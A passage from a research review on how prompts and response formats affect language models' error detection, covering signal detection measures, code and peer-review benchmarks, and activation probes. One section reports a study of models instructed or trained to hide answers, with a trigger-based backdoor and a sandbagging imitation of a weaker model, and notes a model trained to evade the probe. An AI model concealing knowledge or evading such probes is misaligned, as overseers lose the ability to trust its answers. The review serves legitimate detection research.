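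However, neither change isolates a single cause. The instruction also told the models not to solve a flawed problem, which ruled out the corrections that had caused many of the earlier misses. As with Opus 4.8, the new field may have encouraged checking. The two single-change conditions also ran about a day and a half after the others, which matters because Opus 5 had rejected 3, 6 and 9 of the same nine problems in three unwarned runs.

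The full warning made some models outside this group perform worse. GPT-5.5 had already rejected every flawed problem in the same nine pairs without the warning. With it, GPT-5.5 also rejected two sound problems, and the number of pairs it got entirely right fell from seven to four.

### Noticing a flaw and then discounting it

A model may also name a flaw and then ignore it. Of the 26 answers that named a flaw but had the status "solved", 17 corrected the problem and solved the corrected version. These 17 are poor evidence of ignoring a flaw, because they used what the model had noticed to make the correction. The other nine gave numbers for the impossible situation itself, and Opus 4.8 wrote five of them. In some of those five, it recognised that a load was beyond the point of collapse and then calculated the forces that would remain in the beam after unloading.

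*CausalT5k* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning, suggests that this is common. It tests whether a model recognises a flaw in a causal claim, such as a hidden third factor, and whether its final answer reflects that flaw. Llama 3.3 70B named the flaw in 91.2 per cent of 1,000 cases, but in 49.5 per cent it named the flaw and gave a final answer that did not follow from it, such as still endorsing the claim. GPT-3.5 did the same in 51.1 per cent.

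Judging a claim is closer to error detection than solving a beam problem is, and the option to reject the claim gives the model a place for its objection. But a remark that a claim "may be confounded" can be a routine caveat. A calculated rise of 3.49 millimetres that contradicts a gauge reading is stronger evidence that the model noticed a problem.

Sometimes the final field contradicts the reasoning for no apparent reason. *MindTopo* describes a model that looks for gaps in a fence, concludes that there are none and then enters 1 in the answer field. In another example, a model counts three holes in an object in its reasoning but answers 4. The task was to give the correct number, and the field had room for it, so neither the lack of a place to report the finding nor a request for a solution can explain these contradictions.

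*MindTopo* does not separately report how often final answers contradict the reasoning. It includes these contradictions in a broader category, failures to follow instructions, which accounts for 189 of the 560 labelled reasoning failures (34 per cent). That category also includes answers in the wrong format and answers cut off before the end, which made up most of one model's share. On questions about knots, the category accounts for 33 per cent of the failures, and the researchers say these are "often" final answers that contradict the reasoning. The labelled sample covers only two models and only wrong answers, so it cannot show how often contradictions occur overall.

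### The difference from a bare has_error field

A model can object in a has_error field by answering "true", and it is prompted to look for errors, not to solve a problem that happens to contain one. The two best-supported explanations in Yang and Wang's experiment therefore do not account for a wrong "false". Discounting still could, if the model registers the error but treats it as too minor or too uncertain to report.

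The two cases also differ in how we can tell that the model noticed the flaw. Fable 5.1 wrote about the gauge in the same answer that it marked "solved", so readers can see that it had found the flaw. A bare `{"has_error": false}` contains no such remark, so a tester has to run the model again with another prompt and infer from the second answer what it noticed the first time. A schema with an explanation field falls between the two, since the explanation can contradict the verdict, as it does with some code reviewers.

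Yang and Wang's critique task is the closest of their tests to has_error, and most models found nearly every error in it. The models could work through the solution in prose before the closing JSON object, which they can't do when has_error is the only output.

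## Prompts that find more errors and prompts that only report more

Models usually report more errors when a prompt tells them to look for errors, as they did with the mechanics problems. Such a prompt may improve detection or only lower the threshold for reporting an error. Two measures from signal detection theory, a statistical method psychologists use to study how people notice faint signals, help distinguish these effects.

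### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that each text gives the model some amount of evidence of an error, and that the model reports an error when this amount exceeds a threshold. Flawed texts give more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap, since a sound text can look odd and a real mistake can be subtle. If the amounts in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, two numbers describe how the model behaves:

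*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

*H* is the detection rate and *F* is the false-alarm rate. The function *z* converts a rate into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1.

Sensitivity, or *d*′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. It is zero if the model flags sound texts as often as flawed ones. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A positive *c* is a bias against reporting errors, and a negative *c* is a bias toward reporting them.

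Suppose a model checks 200 flawed and 200 sound texts, once with a has_error field and once in free form (the counts are invented).

| | Structured verdict | Free form |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed texts reported | 90 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Sound texts reported | 10 of 200 | 21 of 200 |
| Detection rate, *H* | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| False-alarm rate, *F* | 0.05 | 0.105 |
| *z*(*H*) | −0.13 | 0.25 |
| *z*(*F*) | −1.64 | −1.25 |
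| *d*′ | 1.52 | 1.51 |
| *c* | 0.89 | 0.50 |

The model finds 30 more errors in free form, but *d*′ is practically the same and only *c* has fallen. A prompt that kept the has_error field and made the model answer "true" on less evidence could have produced the same result. If the model had found 120 errors in free form with only 10 false alarms, *d*′ would have been 1.90, and the model would have been better at separating flawed texts from sound ones.

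Balanced accuracy would be misleading here. It rises from 0.70 to 0.75 because it is higher when the threshold is close to the midpoint, even if the model's ability to separate the texts hasn't changed.

With 200 texts of each kind, each value of *d*′ is uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction, so a small improvement could go unnoticed. The formulas also assume the bell curves have the same width. If flawed texts vary more than sound ones in how much evidence they give, a change in the threshold alone can alter *d*′.

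### Prompts that moved the threshold

*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge how well an assistant uses what it knows about a user. Each of its 403 scenarios has one good and one flawed response, so the benchmark can measure both detection and false alarms. In one scenario, a user insists on a fully online course, but later gets more predictable working hours and says a partly in-person course would be fine. The good response accounts for this change, while the flawed one still looks only for online courses.

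The models had to decide whether each response used the user's information correctly, too little or too much. Liu and colleagues compared three prompts:

- The basic prompt asked for a verdict in one step.
- The evidence-first prompt asked for a list of the user's relevant preferences, and a second call then judged the response against that list.
- The state-table prompt asked for a table showing whose preference each one was, whether it was still current and how much weight it should have, followed by a verdict.

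All three prompts required the verdict in a JSON object, so the results reflect changes in the steps before the verdict more than a change between fields and prose. The table gives the detection and false-alarm rates in per cent, followed by the *d*′ calculated from them.

| Model | One step | Evidence first | State table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 66.5 / 24.6 / 1.11 | 71.0 / 29.0 / 1.11 | 60.3 / 16.1 / 1.25 |
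| GLM-5 | 64.3 / 12.2 / 1.53 | 65.8 / 16.1 / 1.40 | 62.5 / 10.9 / 1.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.5 / 10.9 / 1.55 | 65.0 / 16.4 / 1.36 | 54.8 / 11.4 / 1.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.0 / 2.5 / 1.49 | 42.4 / 6.0 / 1.36 | 18.1 / 1.5 / 1.26 |

With the evidence-first prompt, all four models found more errors and raised more false alarms. Average *c* fell from 0.55 to 0.37, while *d*′ stayed the same or fell slightly. With the state table, all four found fewer errors, three raised fewer false alarms, and average *c* rose to 0.73. Someone who tested only flawed responses would have preferred the evidence-first prompt, even though it made no model better at telling good responses from flawed ones.

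Both changes did more than add steps. The state-table prompt also told the model not to assume that the response contained an error, which alone could have made it more cautious. In the evidence-first method, the second call did not include the conversation, so the model may have objected to details that the conversation would have justified. Liu and colleagues saw this in another test, where they gave models only the turns containing the relevant preferences. They examined 50 of the resulting false alarms and traced 78 per cent to missing context.

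The *d*′ values are approximate because most errors counted as detected only if the model also correctly identified whether the response used too little or too much information. With a has_error field, they would have counted as detected either way.

Detection rates alone can be very misleading in this benchmark. A program that always answered "too much" would score 67.7 per cent, higher than any of the four models with the basic prompt, but it would also flag every good response.

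A detection rate can also stay nearly the same when sensitivity falls. On 50 scenarios, the researchers deleted the parts of the conversation stating the relevant preferences. Average detection across five models fell only from 64.4 to 60.8 per cent, but false alarms rose from 12.4 to 67.6 per cent. This lowered *d*′ from about 1.5 to slightly below zero, so the models could no longer tell responses with errors from those without.

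When models saw the good and flawed responses side by side, they picked the better one 89 per cent of the time. Signal detection theory predicts most of the improvement over separate verdicts, so it doesn't necessarily mean that those verdicts hid knowledge. A model comparing two responses only has to choose the one with less evidence of an error, so its threshold doesn't matter. Its expected accuracy is the share of the bell curve below *d*′/√2, which is about 86 per cent for a *d*′ of 1.5.

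### Code reviewers that must explain and correct

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short Python functions met a written requirement. They used more than 700 tasks, each with a correct and a buggy version. One prompt asked only for yes or no, and another asked for yes or no followed by a short explanation. The full prompt asked for yes or no and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected function.

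The table shows the results on HumanEval, a set of 164 tasks. Each cell gives the percentage of buggy functions the model rejected, then the percentage of correct functions it rejected.

| Model | Yes/no only | With explanation | With explanation and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6 / 26.2 | 100 / 58.5 | 100 / 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.6 / 26.2 | 98.8 / 34.1 | 99.4 / 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.5 / 25.6 | 92.7 / 23.2 | 94.5 / 34.1 |
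| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 / 57.3 | 93.3 / 86.6 | 93.9 / 84.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 93.3 / 35.9 | 85.4 / 31.1 | 95.1 / 48.8 |

GPT-4o changed the most. When it only had to answer yes or no, it accepted 4 buggy functions and rejected 43 correct ones. With the full prompt, it accepted no buggy functions but rejected 120 correct ones. On MBPP, a larger set of tasks, the share of correct functions it rejected rose from 36 to 88 per cent.

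The formula for *d*′ fails when a model catches every bug, because *z*(1) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of detections and false alarms and 1 to each total. With this correction, GPT-4o's *d*′ on HumanEval falls from about 2.6 to 2.1, and *c* falls from −0.6 to −1.7. The model becomes much more likely to call code buggy and, if anything, slightly worse at telling buggy code from correct code.

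The verdict came before the explanation in every prompt, and GPT-4o has no hidden thinking phase, so the request for an explanation could have influenced the verdict, but the explanation itself could not. The full prompt asked for an explanation and a correction only if the answer was "no", which may have made "no" seem like the expected answer.

The results for the other models are less clear. Claude caught 3 more bugs with the full prompt but raised 16 more false alarms. Mistral became more lenient when it had to explain its verdict, and stricter when it also had to correct the code. Gemini's apparent rise in false alarms may not be real. Jin and Chen report a second set of results for the full prompt, in which Gemini rejected 25 per cent of the correct HumanEval functions, about the same as with the yes/no prompt, rather than 34 per cent.

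The explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code also suggest that the models were not finding hidden faults. Jin and Chen classified 4,190 of these explanations. In nearly half, the model claimed a general logic error, often without giving an example that would make the function fail. In 14 per cent, it relied on a requirement that was not in the task.

Running the code did help. When a model rejected a function and proposed a correction, the researchers tested both versions and often reversed the verdict if the original passed. On HumanEval, GPT-4o's false alarm rate fell from 71 to 23 per cent, while the share of bugs it missed rose only from 0 to 1.8 per cent. But the tests included the benchmark's own, so the gain does not show that the model judged the code any better.

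### Explanations that contradict the verdict

Jin and Chen also had GPT-4o check whether each explanation supported its verdict. GPT-4o's own answers contained 61 contradictions, and in 93 per cent of these it rejected the code but gave an explanation that supported it. Gemini had 147, and in 88 per cent of them it accepted the code but described a fault. Llama had 98 and Mistral 158, and in nearly three quarters of these they also accepted code they described as faulty. Each model gave more than 2,800 answers to the two prompts that asked for explanations. If the check covered them all, the four models contradicted themselves in about 2 to 6 per cent of their answers.

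An answer that accepts the code but describes a fault closely resembles the has_error pattern. But Jin and Chen do not report how many of these answers were about buggy code. If the function was correct, the verdict was right and the explanation raised a false alarm. The verdict also came first, so a model may have noticed the fault only while writing the explanation, in which case the verdict did not hide anything the model already knew.

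A model may also reach the correct verdict but misdiagnose the bug. When models correctly rejected buggy code under the full prompt, their explanations described the right symptom, such as a wrong output, in more than 90 per cent of cases. But they named the right type of bug in only 38 to 75 per cent, depending on the model and the benchmark.

Some of these mismatches seem harsh. In one function for counting digits, a loop should have run until a number reached 0 but stopped at 12. The explanation correctly identified the stopping condition as the error, but the check counted this as a misdiagnosis because the explanation described the bug as missing logic instead of a wrong value.

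### Naming the errors to look for

Some prompts make models better at detecting errors. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, studied step-by-step explanations of moral judgments about a picture and a short description. They took sound explanations and removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail. They tried three prompts for finding these errors. The table gives the results for missing steps, with the *d*′ calculated from each pair of rates.

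| Prompt | Omissions detected | False alarms on sound explanations | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic question about errors | 31% | 20% | 0.35 |
| Names the types of error | 79% | 20% | 1.65 |
| Targets omissions | 90% | 50% | 1.28 |

Naming the types of error in the prompt raised detection by 48 percentage points without adding false alarms. A lower threshold can't explain this, because it would have made the models flag more sound explanations too. The value of *c* also fell, from 0.67 to 0.02, but only because the midpoint between the two curves moved as they moved further apart. With the prompt that targeted omissions, the models found even more of them, but they also flagged half of the sound explanations, and *d*′ was lower.

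The gain probably came partly from clarifying the task. A model asked to find errors, like a person, may not count a missing step as one. Listing omissions as a type of error makes it clear that the task includes checking for gaps. This explanation fits the results for contradictions and invented details, where detection depended much less on the prompt.

These omissions are protocol-induced blind spots, but the wording of the task caused them. Nothing in the comparison suggests that the response fields kept the models from reporting what they knew.

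The result also differs from Fox and colleagues' finding, as their prompt changes did not make models usefully better at recognising incomplete clinical notes. The clinical task may be harder, since a judge has to compare the note with a whole consultation and decide which facts matter, whereas a missing step in an argument can leave a visible gap.

The 79 per cent figure is uncertain. Park and colleagues write that they used the prompt naming the error types in their main analysis, but six models found only 30 to 68 per cent of the omissions there. Elsewhere they describe the main prompt as the generic question they also asked people. The comparison of prompts may therefore have used a different sample or model, and it needs repeating before anyone relies on the size of the gain.

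*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found a similar improvement in manuscript reviews but does not report false alarms. Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 machine-learning manuscripts. For example, he changed a number in the abstract to contradict the results, or rewrote a sentence so that it no longer matched a figure. Two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, then reviewed the manuscripts.

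With an ordinary review prompt, the models found 12.1 per cent of the errors. They found 22.2 per cent when the prompt also told them to check the numbers in the abstract against the results, and claims about figures against the figures themselves. Both prompts required JSON, so response format did not cause the difference.

Alharbi also had the models review sound manuscripts, but only with the ordinary prompt, so it is unknown whether the instruction to check also increased false alarms. If false alarms had risen from 5 to 11 per cent, for example, *d*′ would have stayed about the same. These models could plausibly raise false objections, since in half of their reviews of manuscripts without figures they described figures they had not received.

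The scoring provides some protection against lucky hits, because an error counted as found only if the review identified both where it was and what was wrong. Vague objections would not have raised the score, but a longer list of specific ones could have. The instruction also described the kinds of contradiction that Alharbi had inserted, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error.

### An audit of AI peer reviewers

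The most detailed comparison of short and long review prompts is in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made four copies of each of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. They added no errors to one copy and normally added four to each of the other three: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in a citation and one of a more general kind. The 357 added errors ranged from subtle to blatant. A subtle mathematical error might be a wrong sign on a minor term, and a blatant general one might be an abstract that contradicted the paper.

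The researchers gave each model two prompts. The free-form prompt was a single sentence asking for a journal-style referee report. The structured prompt was 978 lines long and contained instructions from Skepthical, their own reviewing system. They also tested Claude Code, an agent that can read files and run programs, with the same one-sentence prompt and with Skepthical's instructions. Three other models judged whether each report had found the inserted errors.

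The table shows the percentage of inserted errors that each reviewer found with the free-form prompt, then with the structured one.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 → 61.3 | 63.9 → 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 → 53.3 | 43.9 → 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 → 37.3 | 11.1 → 51.1 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | 28.8 → 61.0 | 34.4 → 73.3 |

The structured prompt helped Gemini and Claude on both sets of papers. GPT-5.5 already found most of the errors with a one-sentence prompt, and the structured prompt helped it a lot only on the machine learning papers.

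The audit's false-positive rate differs from the false-alarm rate used to calculate *d*′. Zubeldia and colleagues counted each reviewer's objections to the clean papers and reported the share that were clearly false. Because this is a share of objections, not of clean papers, it can rise even when a reviewer makes fewer false claims.

This happened with GPT-5.5 on the machine-learning papers. It raised 131 objections to the clean papers with the free-form prompt, of which 12 were false, and 69 with the structured prompt, of which 9 were false. The false-positive rate rose from 9 to 13 per cent, although there were fewer false objections.

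With the structured prompt, GPT-5.5 also found about 31 more of the 180 errors inserted in these papers. A lower reporting threshold would normally produce more objections to clean papers, so this looks like a real improvement in detection. On astrophysics, its false-positive rate fell from 8.7 to 3.4 per cent, while its detection rate hardly changed.

The result for Claude Opus 4.7 is less clear. Its detection rate on astrophysics rose by nearly 17 points, but its false-positive rate rose from 1.0 to 5.2 per cent. Part of this increase may have come from the kinds of objection it raised. With the short prompt, the models made almost no objections about mathematics or numbers in the clean papers. Across the stronger systems, 30 per cent of objections to mathematics were false on astrophysics and 67 per cent on machine learning, compared with 3 per cent of general objections. A prompt that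 makes a model check more equations can therefore lead it to find more mathematical errors and make more false claims about mathematics, even if its reporting threshold stays the same.

Claude Code provides the best evidence of how the structured prompt helped. The model and tools were the same with both prompts, but the structured prompt raised detection by 32 points on astrophysics and 39 on machine learning, and lowered the false-positive rate on both. On the astrophysics papers, the agent given the one-sentence prompt read each paper and wrote its report. With the structured prompt, it often took several more steps before reporting, and it wrote 21 programs to check calculations. This extra checking fits the explanation that poor protocols can weaken the reasoning needed to find an error.

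The instructions also described what to look for. Skepthical has separate parts for mathematics, numbers, citations and general problems, the same four categories as the inserted errors. The structured prompt therefore had an advantage similar to that of the prompt in which Park and colleagues named the error types. The researchers had finalized Skepthical's prompts before the test and did not adjust them to the papers, but a benchmark with other kinds of errors might show a smaller gain.

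Prompt length does not seem to be what matters. GPT-5.5 found 68.9 per cent of the errors in astrophysics with a concise version of the structured prompt, compared with 61.3 per cent with the full version. In machine learning, it found 76.1 per cent with the concise version and 81.1 per cent with the full one, though the concise version still did better than the single-sentence prompt.

Better instructions cannot supply information that the model lacks. In astrophysics, Skepthical itself found 47 per cent of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 27 per cent. Skepthical always retrieves the cited papers, which Claude Code could have done but never did. In machine learning, where the models seemed to have more information about the literature, Skepthical had no such advantage.

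The audit is good evidence that detailed instructions can improve error detection, though it tested for false claims on only 15 clean papers from each field, and people checked the scoring of detections on just one paper. It does not show that models detect errors better when they give structured responses instead of free-form ones, because the two prompts also differed in the checks and the amount of work they required, as well as in any layout required for the report. Measuring the effect of response format would have required giving a model the same 978 lines of instructions twice and changing only the form of its answer.

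## Telling hidden knowledge from missing knowledge

If a model returns "false" for the ointment passage but corrects the rate under another prompt, the correction doesn't show that it knew the rate was wrong when it returned "false". It may have done the division only when the second prompt gave it space to calculate.

The knowledge was hidden if the network had already registered the mismatch but the answer did not reflect it. It was unused if the model could have done the division but didn't. It was missing if the model could not have found the error from what it had, for example because the passage gave only the rate, and the number of patients was in a table the model never received. A correct answer under a second prompt with the same material makes missing knowledge unlikely, but it rarely separates hidden from unused knowledge.

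### The same error in the model's own reply

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models correct an error more readily when it comes from someone else. Each item has two versions, with the same incorrect text placed either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. In one item, the question is 1 + 1 and the supplied answer is 3. The model corrected the 3 at length when it came from the user, but when the 3 was in its own reply, it ended the reply there.

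The benchmark has 286 trivial questions like this one, with answers that are off by one or name the wrong one of two options. It also has 1,313 grade-school word problems with an error that GPT-4.1 inserted into the solution, and 448 solutions to harder problems with errors that a language model actually made.

Tsui measures the difference between the two versions as a "blind spot":

Blind spot = 1 − *A*(own) / *A*(user)

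*A* is the share of items on which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 got 99.7 per cent right when the error was the user's and 42.7 per cent when the error was its own, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 0.57. A value of 0 means the source of the error makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from its own errors. Because the measure is a ratio, it can be large even when accuracy is low in both versions. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a blind spot of 0.79 on the harder solutions, where its accuracy fell from 38 to 8 per cent, but only 0.63 on the word problems, where it fell from 88 to 33 per cent.

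Across 14 open-weight models without a thinking phase, the average blind spot was 64.5 per cent. Adding "Wait" after the error in the model's reply reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent. The table shows the models' average accuracy in per cent.

| Position of the error | Trivial questions | Word problems | Harder solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
| Model's own reply | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
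| Model's own reply, followed by "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |

The experiment varied whose error it was but kept the response format fixed as free text. A has_error field usually concerns someone else's text, and the models did well when the error was someone else's. Still, the results show that a model can overlook an error it is able to correct. Room for reasoning is unlikely to explain the difference on the trivial questions, since 1 + 1 takes no working. On the word problems, "Wait" may have led the models to solve the problem again, in which case the knowledge was unused rather than hidden. Every item contains an error, so the benchmark can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

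Tsui also changed the activations of two small models while leaving the text unchanged. He calculated the average difference between each model's activations when an error was its own and when it was the user's, then subtracted this difference as the model processed its own error. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the word problems from 1.9 to as much as 31.4 per cent, while a random change of the same size raised it to only 2.8 per cent. The model's internal representation of whose error it was therefore caused at least some of the failures.

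Tests with inserted errors probably overstate how much knowledge goes unused, because a model that would never write "1 + 1 = 3" itself already knows the right answer. Tsui also took errors that three small models had made on their own and moved them to the user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of cases. Many of the remaining errors probably reflect things the models did not know, though some may have gone uncorrected for another reason.

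### Later tests on newer models

Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on nine models, none newer than 2025. They put a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's own reasoning and told it to check its work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. They counted a correction only if the model named the wrong claim and rejected it.

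GPT-4o did so in 40 per cent of 30 trials when the claim appeared only in its own reasoning, and in 90 per cent when a user's message repeated it. Claude Sonnet 4's rate rose from 53 to 93 per cent. The two reasoning models, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B, did not improve significantly with the user's message.

These versions differ in more than the speaker, because repeating a claim also draws attention to it. Chen and colleagues checked this on one model by repeating the claim inside brackets or tags without attributing it to anyone. They concluded that part of the gain came from setting the claim apart and part from the role attached to it.

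The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim, so the change mainly affected what they reported. This result is closer to the has_error pattern than Tsui's measure is, which counts right answers. Detection and correction rates can differ widely: in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 81.5 per cent of its errors but corrected 26.8 per cent, while a Claude model detected 10.1 per cent and corrected 29.1 per cent.

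*SIRIS* (2026) tested newer models but did not vary who made the error. The models judged whether recommendations still held when a simulator was flawed, then reviewed their own choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15.

### Reading a withheld answer from activations

A more direct approach is to record a model's activations before it answers, so that nothing it writes later, under any prompt, can affect them. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2024) drew attention to this approach and reported that a model can represent the right answer internally while writing a wrong one.

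Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, studied models that withhold answers because someone has told or trained them to. The method borrows from a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to it. Dingeto does the same with multiple-choice questions:

1. Take questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to conceal anything, and record the activations at the last token of each option.
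2. For each question, subtract the average activations of the wrong options from those of the correct one. The average of these differences over all the questions is a direction, *w*.
3. For each option in a new question, calculate the score *r* = *x* · *w*, where *x* is the option's activations. The option with the highest score is the one that the model "recognises".

Suppose a question asks what percentage 30 is of 40 and offers 65, 75, 85 and 95. A model told to give a wrong answer picks 85. If 75 gets the highest score based on the model's activations, those activations still distinguish the right answer from the others.

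A correct option might also stand out for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge, such as its wording. Dingeto therefore applied the same method to questions whose answers the model did not know. If the method picked the right answers to those questions just as often, it would not be measuring knowledge. The table shows how often it picked the right answer, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

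| Reason for the wrong answer | Questions the model knew | Questions it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to deceive (eight models) | 70–87 | 28–40 |
| Training to answer wrongly unless a trigger appears | 85 | 30 |
| Training to imitate a weaker model | 63 | 34 |
| Alteration by other researchers (two models) | 90 and 93 | about 30 |
| Removal of the knowledge by "unlearning" | 39 | 35 |

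The paper's abstract gives 85 to 93 per cent for the forms of concealment after the first, but that range excludes the 63 per cent for the model that imitated a weaker one. In the unlearning test, which covered one method on one model, recognition fell from 85 per cent to about the level for questions whose answers the model had never known, as one would expect if the knowledge were missing.

A weak signal does not prove that knowledge is missing, because Dingeto trained one model to keep its ability while driving the signal down to the level seen on questions it could not answer. The method also needs a list of possible answers, and picking "75 per cent" from four options is easier than noticing an unmarked error in a passage. There is also no reason to think that a has_error field makes a model withhold answers as these instructions and training did. Only the method, including the comparison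 with items that the model does not know, carries over to error detection.

### A model that approved every conclusion

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested a format closer to a has_error field. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises and told it to answer only "YES" or "NO". Half of the 1,200 conclusions contained a single change that made them invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, which is equivalent to setting has_error to "false" for every text.

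The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, and tested it on kinds of argument that were not in its training data. The probe reached an AUC of 0.96, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one.

Most of this information was also in the model's own output scores. The score for "YES" was higher than the score for "NO" in all 1,200 cases, but usually by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid (AUC 0.89). If the margin is 3.5 for a valid conclusion and 2.4 for an invalid one (invented figures), the model answers "YES" to both. Requiring a margin of about 2.9, a threshold the researchers fitted on other arguments, separates them. This change alone raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent.

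So the model did have knowledge that was hidden, mostly by its reporting threshold. In the same experiment, accuracy rose by 40 points, to 90 per cent, when the model could write up to 2,048 tokens before answering. A better threshold could have supplied about 31 of those points without further reasoning.

Even here, the probe measured more than logical checking. With the premises removed, it still reached an AUC of 0.82, because many of the altered conclusions sounded implausible on their own. A second task avoided this problem. It described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether a stated final position was right, which nobody can judge without the moves. For paths of four to six moves, the probe reached an AUC of only 0.58 and the output scores 0.54. The model again answered "YES" every time, but this time a better threshold could recover almost nothing.

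The amount of hidden knowledge fell quickly as the models got larger. Qwen3-4B answered 93 per cent of the logic questions correctly, and the probe's AUC was only 0.01 higher than that of the model's output scores. Qwen3-8B scored 85 per cent when it could write freely and 94 per cent when software restricted it to "YES" or "NO", because 113 of its free answers contained neither word. All of these models are small, so the results provide little evidence of how common hidden verdicts are in the strongest current models.

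In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, on trivia questions. They showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct ("Y" or "N"), and then asked for a second answer. The model approved 98 per cent of its correct answers and 68 per cent of its wrong ones, giving a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent and a detection rate of 32 per cent. It was strongly biased against reporting errors.

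After approving a wrong answer, the model still changed it 27 per cent of the time, and roughly 28 to 40 per cent of the changed answers were right. So in about one case in ten, it approved a wrong answer and then supplied the right one. In those cases the verdict understated what the model could do, but they were a small share of the errors it missed. The corrections were also second attempts, so they don't prove that the model knew the right answer when it gave its verdict.

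The activations immediately after the first answer predicted the "Y" or "N" verdict very well. This does not by itself show hidden knowledge, because a probe can predict a wrong "Y" without detecting any sign in the activations that the verdict is wrong. When the researchers instead predicted which changed answers would be right, the AUC was only 0.61. The model's stated confidence and other visible signals did no better than chance at this.

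### Why a readable signal may be unusable

A probe is a separate tool that learns from labelled examples which combination of thousands of activations goes with an error, but the network may not use that combination when it produces an answer. The probe may also detect something that merely accompanies errors. If the flawed passages in a test are harder to read, for example, a probe can do well by detecting difficulty. Villuri and colleagues found a similar problem when models wrote their own conclusions. Ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the activations did.

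*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes a signal that appeared to have little effect on the answer. The researchers inserted errors into the material that five models were reasoning about. A probe detected the errors almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.98, but its score did not predict whether an error would reach the final answer. When the models reasoned step by step, the probe did just as well, yet accuracy on the items with errors fell to 1.2 per cent.

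Researchers can test whether a model uses a signal by changing the signal and seeing whether the answer changes. When Dingeto added the recognition direction to the activations of a wrong option, Gemma 2 9B chose that option 19 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for random directions. This shows that the model uses the direction, but not that it needs it. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a probe could tell wrong reasoning from right with an AUC of 0.95, although the models expressed nearly equal confidence in both. But when the researchers replaced the activations in wrong solutions with those from right ones, the output became incoherent and accuracy fell to zero. They concluded that the signal does not control the answer. The test is too crude to settle this, because a change that makes the output incoherent would also hide any useful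 effect.

None of these experiments measured a model's activations as it filled in a has_error field and compared the result with a free-form comment on the same text.

### Errors that the model has no way to see

Sometimes a model misses an error because the evidence is not in the prompt. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved were not enough to answer the question. A judge model read this reply three times without the passages and found nothing wrong. When it also received the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

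The same reply would have been correct if the passages hadn't mentioned cost. A judge that is given only the reply has the same input in both cases, so it has no basis for different verdicts. More reasoning or a different response format can't give it the information in the passages.

Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Each judge assessed every claim with and without the document. Balanced accuracy, for which chance is 0.5, was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The document made far more difference than the choice of judge, although the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. The scores without the document were above chance, probably because general knowledge is enough to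 reject some claims.

A judge that lacks information can still report errors in most sentences. On sentences from news summaries, Gemini without the article flagged 93 per cent of the wrong sentences and 80 per cent of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84 per cent of the wrong sentences and 31 per cent of the correct ones. Calculated from these rates, its sensitivity (*d*′) rose from about 0.6 to 1.5, even though it caught fewer of the wrong sentences.

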